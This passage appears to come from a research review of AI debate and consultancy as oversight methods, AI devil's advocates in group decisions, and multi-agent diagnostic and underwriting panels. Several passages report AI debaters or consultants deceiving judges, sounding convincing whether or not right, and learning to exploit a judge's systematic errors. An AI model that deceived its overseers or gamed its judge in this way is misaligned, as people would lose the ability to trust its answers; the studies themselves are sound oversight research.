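One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, and an opponent is less useful when the judge can already tell that the consultant is wrong. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time if it defended the right one.

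*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate between models beat consultancy on questions about texts the judge couldn't see. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) points out that this comparison is weak because the model acting as judge agreed with the most persuasive consultants more than 90% of the time. Since half of all consultants defend the wrong answer, such a judge can't do much better than chance, which makes almost any alternative look good by comparison.

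Kenton and colleagues used models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate again did well on reading questions where the judge could not see the text. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

Debate has an advantage when the judge can't see the text, because she starts with almost no information. In 97% of the debates Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's first probability estimate was between 35% and 65%. Each quotation from the text then gives her information, so her accuracy can rise even if neither debater refutes anything. A judge who has the text or knows the subject gains only if the arguments correct a mistake in her reasoning or point out something she overlooked.

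The hospital's case lies between the two. The head of procurement can read the bids, but if they run to 600 pages she will read only a few pages, and advisers who quote the decisive ones will tell her something new. In these experiments the judge could rely on every quotation being exact, so the hospital's system would have to check each quotation against the bid automatically.

### Judges who already have an opinion

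*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 because people can have strong views about them, unlike a science fiction story they have never read. The participants, selected from 650 candidates, were 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. They judged whether claims were true, using a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles.

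GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, with scientific sources to cite. The judge recorded an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each lasting about 11 minutes. The judges were right in these shares of sessions:

| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
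|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate but improved sceptical judges' accuracy, so debate's lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges. The lead among sceptical judges could be due to chance. The difference in lead between the two groups is also uncertain, because it was not significant in an analysis that accounted for repeated judgments by the same people.

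Mainstream judges did badly in consultancies because consultants arguing for the wrong answer talked them out of the right one. When a judge began with the right answer and the consultant opposed it, mainstream judges kept their answer 40% of the time and sceptical judges 61%. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of their consultancies, compared with 9% of their debates.

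Debate also gave judges a better sense of how likely they were to be right. Their Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

However, the two groups began with nearly the same accuracy, 64% and 62%. People's general view of the pandemic evidently had little effect on how accurately they judged these claims, so the experiment tests whether mistaken beliefs can be corrected less well than the labels "mainstream" and "sceptical" suggest.

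### A larger test on unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, linked the general belief more closely to the specific question. They wrote 100 pairs of statements covering ten scientific and technical developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Each false statement fits a mistaken view of the whole topic. For instance, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft may believe the United States studied supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and gave up, when in fact it banned such flights.

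The five experiments had 507 participants in total. About half began with the right general view of their topic and half with the wrong one. Where the numbers were uneven, the researchers removed some responses at random. Participants chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements, and then chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

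| What participants did | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate; majority of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate; vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

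In the second row, 19 people switched from a wrong answer to a right one and four switched from right to wrong, a significant improvement. With a consultant, 16 switched from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The third row shows how well people applied what they learned to another question on the same topic, and the rise there was not significant.

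The 16-point gain from debate may be too high an estimate. In two other experiments, 232 people read debates in the same way before discussing them with others. Their accuracy rose by 11 points after the debate in one experiment and by 4 in the other. Across all three groups, a total of 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. That rise is very unlikely to be chance, but 59% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

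It is less certain whether debate works better than consultancy for people. Carro and colleagues report no test comparing the two directly. The combined debate groups ended ten points above the consultancy group, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in nine. The 92 people in the main debate group improved much more than those who questioned a consultant, but they started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve.

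The best result, 65.3%, came from simulated group votes. The researchers afterwards put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their answers by confidence. Only two more groups were correct under this weighting than under a plain majority vote, both before and after the debate.

Members' starting beliefs also affect this figure. In half of the groups, most members started with the right general view, and these groups were right 86% of the time after the debate. The other half were right 44% of the time. At these rates, the overall figure would have been about 55% if three quarters of the groups had leaned the wrong way. A vote in a hospital would probably do less well than it did here on a subject that most people misunderstand.

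When people discussed a debate with one another instead of voting, their accuracy hardly changed (63% to 62%), but they became more confident. Confidence was more informative before the discussion. People who were at least 85% sure after reading a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

### Models in the judge's seat

If models could judge debates well, a hospital could use them to settle routine cases. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models that were weaker than the debaters:

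| Judge | Right before | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 59% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so debate could add little. The order of the arguments also strongly affected some small models. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second, so anyone who uses a small model as a judge should run each debate in both orders.

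Models did better in the COVID-19 experiment. After debate, GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, the same as people. It reached 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues prompted it to judge as a person with particular characteristics and beliefs and also gave the debaters information about that person.

Carro and colleagues also put model judges on panels. They instructed some judges to hold the right general view and others the wrong one, with one more judge on one side than on the other. The judges read a debate, discussed it and answered again. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion made almost no difference when the judges could disagree. When they had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, in part because the researchers counted the 4% of panels that failed to agree as wrong.

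Pressure to conform explains much of the rest. When a consensus was required, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. In panels of copies of one model, minority judges with the right answer tended to switch more often than those with the wrong answer.

In panels of seven that combined different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, while accuracy in panels of seven identical models fell from 51% to 48%. The mixed panels varied both model and persona, so either could explain the better results. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

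### Is it the reply that helps, or hearing both sides?

A debate gives the judge two things that a consultancy lacks, which are the case for the other answer and a reply to each argument. Arnesen and colleagues separated them. They trained a small model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, to argue about stories hidden from the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts. The judge was right in these shares of cases:

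| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

In the third arrangement, double consultancy, both sides make their case without seeing what the other has written. Judges were seven points more accurate with double consultancy than with a single consultant, and nine points more accurate with a debate. The remaining two-point difference may not come from the debaters' replies to each other, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had trained alone. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates.

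Replies might be more useful when the debaters are better. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment rated how well debaters answered their opponents' arguments on a scale from 1 to 5, giving human debaters 2.5 and GPT-4 1.6. The judge's ability matters too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers weakened a model judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words. This judge did better with an argument and a reply than with an argument alone, and better still when the first debater could answer the reply. In preliminary runs, an unweakened judge gained nothing from that third turn.

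In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest that debate should help when the opponent is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. When they varied the judge's size and instructions, debate scores barely changed, while consultancy scores rose and fell with the judge's own ability. Part of debate's original lead came from unusually poor consultancy results, but a smaller lead remained for the larger judge with simpler instructions.

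The hospital could begin with two briefs on the pumps, one arguing for each supplier, and put them side by side. Replies are most likely to be worth reading when the head of procurement can't check a claim herself, such as a disputed one about the alarm software.

### A consultant who is wrong half the time

How debate compares with consultancy depends on how often the consultant is wrong. In these experiments the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, which makes the comparison fair to debate, where one side is always wrong. This also imitates an AI that has learned to sound convincing whether or not it is right. But a hospital would not keep an adviser that was wrong about half its purchases, so consultants in actual use would be wrong less often than in these experiments.

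The COVID-19 results show how much this matters. From the figures that Rahman and colleagues give, judges were right 84% of the time after hearing a consultant who defended the right answer and 37% after hearing one who defended the wrong answer. If the consultant is right in a share q of cases, the judge's accuracy is:

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

With q at 0.5, this gives about 60%, as in the experiment. It equals debate's 70% when q is about 0.7. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, judges would be right 79% of the time. The same calculation for the human experts in Michael and colleagues' experiment gives a break-even point of about 86%. Both estimates assume that judges would treat a more reliable consultant the same way. In practice they would probably trust it more, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

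People who judge better with a debate than with a consultant may still do worse than the AI alone, which is another baseline for any panel. In the experiment on unfamiliar science, the five larger model judges chose the true statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading any arguments. People who had read a debate between two copies of a still more capable model chose it 58% of the time, far less often than if they had simply asked GPT-4o.

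That baseline is not always available, because debate is meant for questions on which nobody can tell whether to trust the AI's own answer. The training data for most of these models probably included the relevant facts. For an ordinary purchase, though, the head of procurement would want to know which supplier each adviser would choose freely, and assigning sides hides this. She could ask for those recommendations first and order a debate only if the advisers disagree or the decision is important enough.

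### Errors that a debater can exploit

Some of the judges' errors have simple remedies. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges reached a wrong verdict in about 24 cases, each of which could have several causes. In 25% of those cases, the judge had stopped after a single round, and in 8% the judge had changed sides and stopped at once, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. Requiring another round in both situations would prevent this. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 46% the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

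Khan and colleagues also traced most wrong verdicts in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, mainly poor choices of quotations. More capable honest debaters should make fewer such mistakes, but dishonest debaters would also improve.

Errors that always go the same way are more serious than random ones, which Buhl and colleagues expect to cancel out when developers use many debates to train a model. Suppose one judge is wrong at random in 20% of debates. The honest side still wins 80% of the time on every kind of question, so training rewards honesty. A second judge is wrong in only 10% of debates but does more damage, because her errors are all on the same kind of question, where she believes a vivid story from one ward over the repair statistics for a thousand pumps. The liar always wins on those questions, so training teaches the model to tell vivid stories.

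Random errors don't cancel out in a single decision. The hospital buys its pumps only once, so if the judge picks the wrong supplier by bad luck, no later purchase will offset the mistake.

Competition between debaters may make a judge's weaknesses harder to exploit. Arnesen and colleagues compared how persuasive their models were to the judge used in training and to a different judge model. The two measures had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests the consultants had partly learned tricks that worked on one judge. But Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 training experiment in which debaters also learned to exploit their judge, even as their answers to mathematical problems improved.

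Voudouris and colleagues (2026), whose argument Carro and colleagues summarise, warn that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest that juries of varied judges might help. A jury can outvote one member's mistake only if the others don't share it. The results for mixed panels of models are encouraging, but the groups of people who mostly began with the same false belief were right less than half the time, even after a debate. None of these juries faced a debater that could search for the claims they were most likely to get wrong, because every debater had to defend a fixed statement. In the pump decision, a nurse and an accountant who judge the debate separately are less likely to fall for the same argument than two accountants.

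## An appointed dissenter in a group decision

A committee can miss an objection that one of its members could have made. Suppose four people choose the pumps together: the head of procurement, two senior doctors and a nurse in her first year. The nurse prefers supplier B and the other three favour A. She may keep quiet because she is outnumbered and one of the doctors writes her appraisal. An old remedy is to appoint someone to object regardless of their private view, and an AI can now take that role. It objects while the members are still making up their minds, unlike a critic that reviews a document before the meeting.

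### Attacking the plan or arguing for a rival one

Management researchers distinguish two methods. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the plan. A devil's advocate would question A's price, its delivery date and the time nurses need to learn the new pumps, without having to favour another supplier.

In dialectical inquiry, which grew out of Mason's work on corporate planning, a second side identifies the assumptions behind the plan, replaces them with opposite ones and builds a rival plan on those. If the case for A assumes that patient numbers will stay the same and that price matters most, the rival side might assume that numbers will grow and that training time matters most, and argue for B. Cosier considered the need to specify an alternative the fundamental difference between the methods, and thought groups might get the benefits of examining assumptions without specifying one.

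*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with consensus groups, whose members discussed the problem until they agreed. Groups that used either method produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to go on working together and more ready to accept the decision. This is a disadvantage of both methods for a committee whose members must carry out what they decide.

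*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) attributes the better results to fuller use of members' abilities. Groups that used either method did better than their average member. This is a modest standard, because a group could also meet it by adopting its best member's plan.

Later experiments had conflicting results on whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a management game, and dialectical inquiry gave the best long-term results. Participants were more satisfied with it than with consensus. Schweiger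 and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, had already warned that the tasks in earlier experiments might have biased the comparison.

Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, used a different baseline, an expert's advice that nobody opposed. Devil's advocacy did better than unopposed advice, but the results for dialectical inquiry were less conclusive. Valacich and Schwenk nevertheless say, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, that both methods do better than unopposed experts. The evidence is therefore stronger for having someone object than for making the objector defend a complete rival plan.

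### The same words from someone who means them

These experiments compare organised opposition with none. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an appointed objector works as well as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant read messages that appeared to come from other group members, but the experimenters had written them in advance. Two members agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups a third argued for a high award, using the same arguments whether stating a true opinion or acting as devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

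Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. In their own experiment, the advocate's real opinion matched the assigned position, contradicted it or was unknown to participants. A sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate, measured by the number and quality of the solutions that participants proposed. The appointment itself seems to weaken the effect of dissent, since even an advocate who believed the assigned position did worse than a sincere dissenter.

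In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that a person who truly disagrees with you stimulates your thinking, whereas you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Nemeth adds that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to speak, even if the challenger is wrong.

Working people show a similar difference. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they prefer, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. But the experiment measured which information the groups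 looked for, not whether they chose well.

A later experiment did measure that. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden-profile task, in which members had to pool facts about four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed found that candidate more often, even when every member's favourite was wrong. A dissenter can evidently help without being right, but nobody in this experiment was told to disagree, so it doesn't show how much an appointed dissenter would have helped.

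### Objecting to the AI or to the majority

An AI has one clear advantage over a person as devil's advocate because it has no place in the group to lose, while a person may feel that theirs is at risk. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested an AI devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 groups, most of them groups of three. Each group judged whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first answered alone and then saw a prediction from an AI model called RiskComp. They discussed the case in a text chat and answered again, and the majority decided.

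The objector was a second AI, GPT-3.5-turbo. In some groups it argued against RiskComp's prediction, and in others against the answer most members had first given. One version posted three short challenges at the start and then stopped. The interactive version checked every message for reasoning about the case and replied with a challenge if that reasoning supported the side it had to oppose. A fifth set of groups had no objector.

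Only the interactive objector to RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no objector. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which for right-or-wrong answers is at most about 7 percentage points, or about half a case in a set of eight. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 5% of the time, and Chiang and colleagues compared four objectors with the control groups, so one such result is weak evidence. Objecting to the majority had no significant effect on accuracy.

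The two targets were often the same. If most members agreed with RiskComp at first, both kinds of objector argued for the same answer. They differed only when the majority had rejected its prediction. The task had only two possible answers, so arguing against one meant supporting the other, and the task therefore can't distinguish devil's advocacy from dialectical inquiry.

The experimenters also deliberately made RiskComp a poor adviser. They excluded many Black defendants with few earlier crimes from its training data, and it was right on only about 56% of the pool from which they drew cases. An objector to RiskComp was therefore right about 44% of the time. A hospital's AI should be right far more often, so its objector would argue for the wrong answer most of the time.

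Even so, no objector significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. Accuracy improved mainly for the kinds of defendants included in RiskComp's training data, not for the group missing from it. Chiang and colleagues suggest telling the objector more about that data. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes giving an objector the AI's explanations to criticize, but does not test this.

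The effects on discussion and on people's feelings were clearer. Members of groups with the interactive objector to RiskComp wrote an estimated 198 more words than members of groups without one. They also rated their own performance lowest, although their groups were the most accurate. On a five-point scale, they rated the usefulness of their teammates' information 3.8, compared with 4.4 in groups without an objector. This resembles the lower satisfaction that Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found among people. A hospital that asked its committee whether the objector had helped could therefore get the wrong answer.

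### Speaking for the junior member

The nurse on the pump committee already has an objection, so an AI might do more good by passing hers on than by inventing one. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a junior member sends the AI a private message, and the AI rewords it and posts it to the group as its own view. When the AI has no message to pass on, it posts a counterargument of its own, so the others can't tell whether an objection came from a colleague.

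The same team tested the system a year later in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 96 people in South Korea and formed 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The researchers told juniors that part of their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. The groups chose a team leader and a contractor, each from three options. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one.

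Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI only posted its own counterarguments, usually as gentle questions, after every eight messages. In the other half, it could also pass on the junior's private messages, a feature that only the junior knew about. The juniors' average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, and the amount they typed were:

| | No AI | AI's own objections | Junior's objections passed on |
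|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Psychological safety here means how free people felt to disagree. Juniors felt less safe when the AI could pass on their views, although this channel was designed to protect them. They were more satisfied when the AI raised its own objections. Seniors' ratings changed little. Juniors also wrote more with the channel, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they sent no more messages than before.

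Interviews suggest that the private channel failed partly because seniors gave the AI's messages little weight. One explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior whose message was ignored knew that the seniors had dismissed their own opinion, whereas no one was snubbed when the seniors ignored a counterargument the AI had generated. Juniors also had to write private messages while following the discussion, then wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the group might have moved on.

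Each AI condition included only 12 juniors, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had already reported higher satisfaction with AI counterarguments in 12 groups, but this is probably not independent support. The juniors' psychological safety scores with the AI have the same average and spread in both publications, so the later one apparently includes the same groups.

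### More discussion without better decisions

Neither publication shows whether the groups chose well. The tasks had no right answer, and decision "quality" meant how satisfied members were with the decision and how feasible they thought it was. About 80% of the decisions in the larger experiment matched what the seniors wanted, but they weren't necessarily bad decisions, since the junior's bold option might have been worse.

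Chiang and colleagues did compare decisions with known outcomes, and so did *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, a master's thesis from Taiwan by Hsu (2026). Hsu's AI was meant to bring out facts that only one member knew, a purpose related to dissent, but it was not an objector. Three people discussed a hidden-profile task in a messaging app. The AI either asked questions that drew out such facts, combined what members had said, did both, or stayed out of the discussion.

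Groups were most accurate when the AI did not intervene. The questioning AI got members to share more of the facts that only they knew, but it also added to their mental load, and their decisions were worse. The combining AI improved members' experience but didn't get them to share enough to decide better. Groups with an AI that did both performed better than the separate effects would predict, but still worse than groups with no intervention. An objector that makes a committee talk longer could likewise leave its members with more points than they can weigh, so longer discussions are poor evidence of better decisions.

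### Whether the group believes the objection

Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model would avoid the insincerity of a human devil's advocate by presenting "genuine opposing viewpoints". But the model was told which side to oppose, and participants knew this. It is therefore an assigned dissenter under Nemeth's distinction, however persuasive its arguments.

If groups treat the AI as an assigned dissenter, they should defend their existing view and rarely change it. Objecting to the majority had no effect, and the seniors ignored the AI, both of which fit this prediction. Neither is strong evidence, because weak arguments would have the same result. GPT-3.5 sometimes repeated itself until people stopped answering, and a newer model might argue better. But better arguments would not entirely remove the problem, since the sincere and assigned dissenters in Nemeth's experiment had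 different effects even though they used the same words.

An AI adviser that had reached a different conclusion by itself would be closer to a real dissenter. Its objection would also be evidence about whether the majority is right, unlike an assigned objection. Suppose that on questions with two answers the committee's majority is right 70% of the time, the adviser is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the adviser disagrees, the majority is wrong in 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, of cases. When it agrees, the majority is wrong in only 10%. If an AI objects every time because it was told to, the majority is still wrong in 30% of cases, so the committee can learn only from the AI's arguments.

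An adviser that is free to disagree will often agree, however, and then nobody challenges the majority. It may also share the committee's mistake. And people may not accept that an AI can mean what it says, and would then discount its disagreement as they discount an assigned objection. Experiments in which a single decision maker hears one AI adviser dissent from the others don't settle this, because the decision maker has no colleagues to side with.

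The nurse's objection is different because a person really believes it. Before the Meeting's *Conviction by Proxy*, an opinion piece, argues that an anonymous doubt is still real dissent as long as the group knows that somebody holds it. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the seniors did not know this because the system hid the fact that anyone disagreed, so a sincere objection looked like an assigned one. Telling the group "one of you has this concern" might make people take the objection more seriously, but in a committee of four, everyone would soon guess who had raised it.

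Researchers could test all of this with Nemeth's design by giving several committees the same objection to supplier A and changing only whether it is attributed to an AI told to object, an AI that had recommended B when free to choose, or an unnamed colleague. None of these AI experiments made that comparison, though Lee and colleagues recommend testing whether groups respond differently to the same message from a person and from an AI. As a precaution, they also suggest having every member reply briefly to an objection before the vote, which a hospital could do with any of the three sources. The nurse would then have to say what she thinks of the training time, and the doctors would have to answer her.

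## Complete systems in medicine, insurance and scientific research

A developer who says that a panel works may mean any of three things. The first is that the panel's output is better than one model's, for example because it names the best pump supplier more often. The second is that people decide better with the panel than without it, so the head of procurement makes better choices. The third is that outcomes are better, so the pumps she buys break down less often and harm fewer patients.

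Claims about a panel's output, its effect on decisions and its effect on outcomes need different tests. Researchers can test output by comparing it with known answers, without anyone acting on it. To test decisions, they have to give the panel to some people and not others, then compare their choices. Testing outcomes takes longest, because someone has to follow the patients or insurance policies for months or years. One kind of improvement may not lead to the next, since a reader may ignore a better recommendation, and a correct diagnosis may not help a patient whose disease has no treatment.

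Even when a panel produces better output, its design may not be the reason. A panel calls a model many times per case, and a single model could use the same amount of computing to answer repeatedly and take a vote, or to check its own work. Without comparing the two, nobody can tell whether the improvement came from the roles or only from the extra computing.

### Five doctors played by one model

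*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

One language model plays five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell these diagnoses apart. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could prove it wrong. Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would add little, and Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The five then agree on the next step, and the cycle repeats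 until they are confident enough to give a diagnosis.

A second model reveals findings from the patient's file only when the panel requests them. If the file has no result for a test, the model invents a plausible one, because answering "not available" would hint that the panel was investigating the wrong thing. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if both would lead to largely the same treatment. The cost of a case is the US price of the tests plus $300 for each visit.

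In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected that an antibiotic had poisoned the patient. It ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel, which also ran on o3, considered poisons available in the hospital in its first round and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a test for toxic alcohols supported this. The total cost was $795.

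The average results were:

| Who made the diagnosis | Right | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with a final one choosing the diagnosis | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel's clearest advantage over o3 was its lower cost. Without a budget, the panel was three percentage points more accurate than o3, but this difference could be due to chance. Only the combination of several panels was significantly more accurate than o3 alone.

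Some of the saving may come from the instructions. When o3 worked alone, it was told to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of price. A single o3 told to avoid unnecessary tests would be a fairer comparison. The combination of several panels also had an advantage, because it used several full runs per case and o3 alone used one. A comparison with equal computing would give o3 as many runs and let a final run choose among its diagnoses. Nori and colleagues consider the computing cost, about $0.15 per case, too low to matter, but that comparison would still be needed to tell whether the roles or the repetition raised accuracy.

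In cases where the panel and o3 disagreed, the researchers found that the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed course, while o3 seemed to stick to its first impression. They give Dr. Challenger part of the credit. But the five versions of the panel they compared all have the same roles and differ in budget, available actions and number of panels, so the comparison can't show how much Dr. Challenger contributed.

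### The physicians' handicap

The comparison with physicians is harder to interpret. Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians, 17 from primary care and four hospital generalists, and asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the original cases are on the internet. In practice, a family doctor facing such a case could look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, though the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set.

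In a later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, the physicians still included no specialists, but they could use reference materials. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that they were right in 36% of the journal cases, compared with 22% for physicians without them. The panel, now running on GPT-5, was right in 83%.

Most of this lead comes from the underlying model. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, GPT-5 alone was right 78.9% of the time, so it accounts for about 43 of the 47 percentage points between the physicians and the panel. The panel also cut spending per case, presumably on tests, by about $3,000 from the roughly $8,400 that GPT-5 spent alone. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 46% to almost 69%, still below GPT-5 alone. A hospital with a weak model would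 therefore gain more from replacing it than from building a panel around it.

With the newer GPT-5.5, the panel raised accuracy from 72% to almost 87%, so the benefit does not necessarily disappear as models improve. But GPT-5.5 alone did worse than the older GPT-5 alone, which suggests the short prompt may have suited it badly. If so, a better prompt could have produced some of the 15-point gain without a panel.

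The later study also included 325 cases of patients admitted to hospital from an emergency department. The panel was right in 80% of them and the physicians in 47%. On these cases, however, the panel did not clearly improve on the model alone in accuracy or cost. With GPT-5.5, the panel and the model alone were both right about 85% of the time. These cases are closer to everyday hospital work than the journal's puzzles, so this result is more relevant to most hospitals.

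Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed the reference diagnoses in 71 of the emergency cases and corrected 13, or 18%. If the unreviewed cases contain similar mistakes, some correct answers were marked wrong. The emergency set also excludes patients who went straight to intensive care and those without an identifiable complaint. The journal cases include no healthy patients, so they can't show how often the panel would diagnose a disease that isn't there.

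The two studies show better output on difficult cases than one ordinary run of the same model, and the main improvement is cheaper testing. They don't show that the panel's advice improves decisions, because the physicians worked without it and no real patient's health depended on the result.

Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study had not begun when the *Science* version appeared. Patients will receive their normal care, and those who agree will also get the system's recommendations, which researchers will compare with the doctors' decisions. This would test the recommendations on real patients. To find out whether doctors decide better with the panel, the researchers would also have to show its advice to some doctors before they decided and withhold it from others.

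### A critic between the first agent and the underwriter

An insurer's underwriters decide whether to cover a business, at what price and on what conditions. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, tested a system that drafts these decisions for them.

The system starts with the application, inspection reports, financial statements and the insurer's guidelines. A first agent lists the risks, checks them against the guidelines, calculates a preliminary price and drafts a recommendation. A critic then compares every fact in the draft with the documents and lists errors and unsupported assumptions. The first agent revises the draft once. Both roles use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

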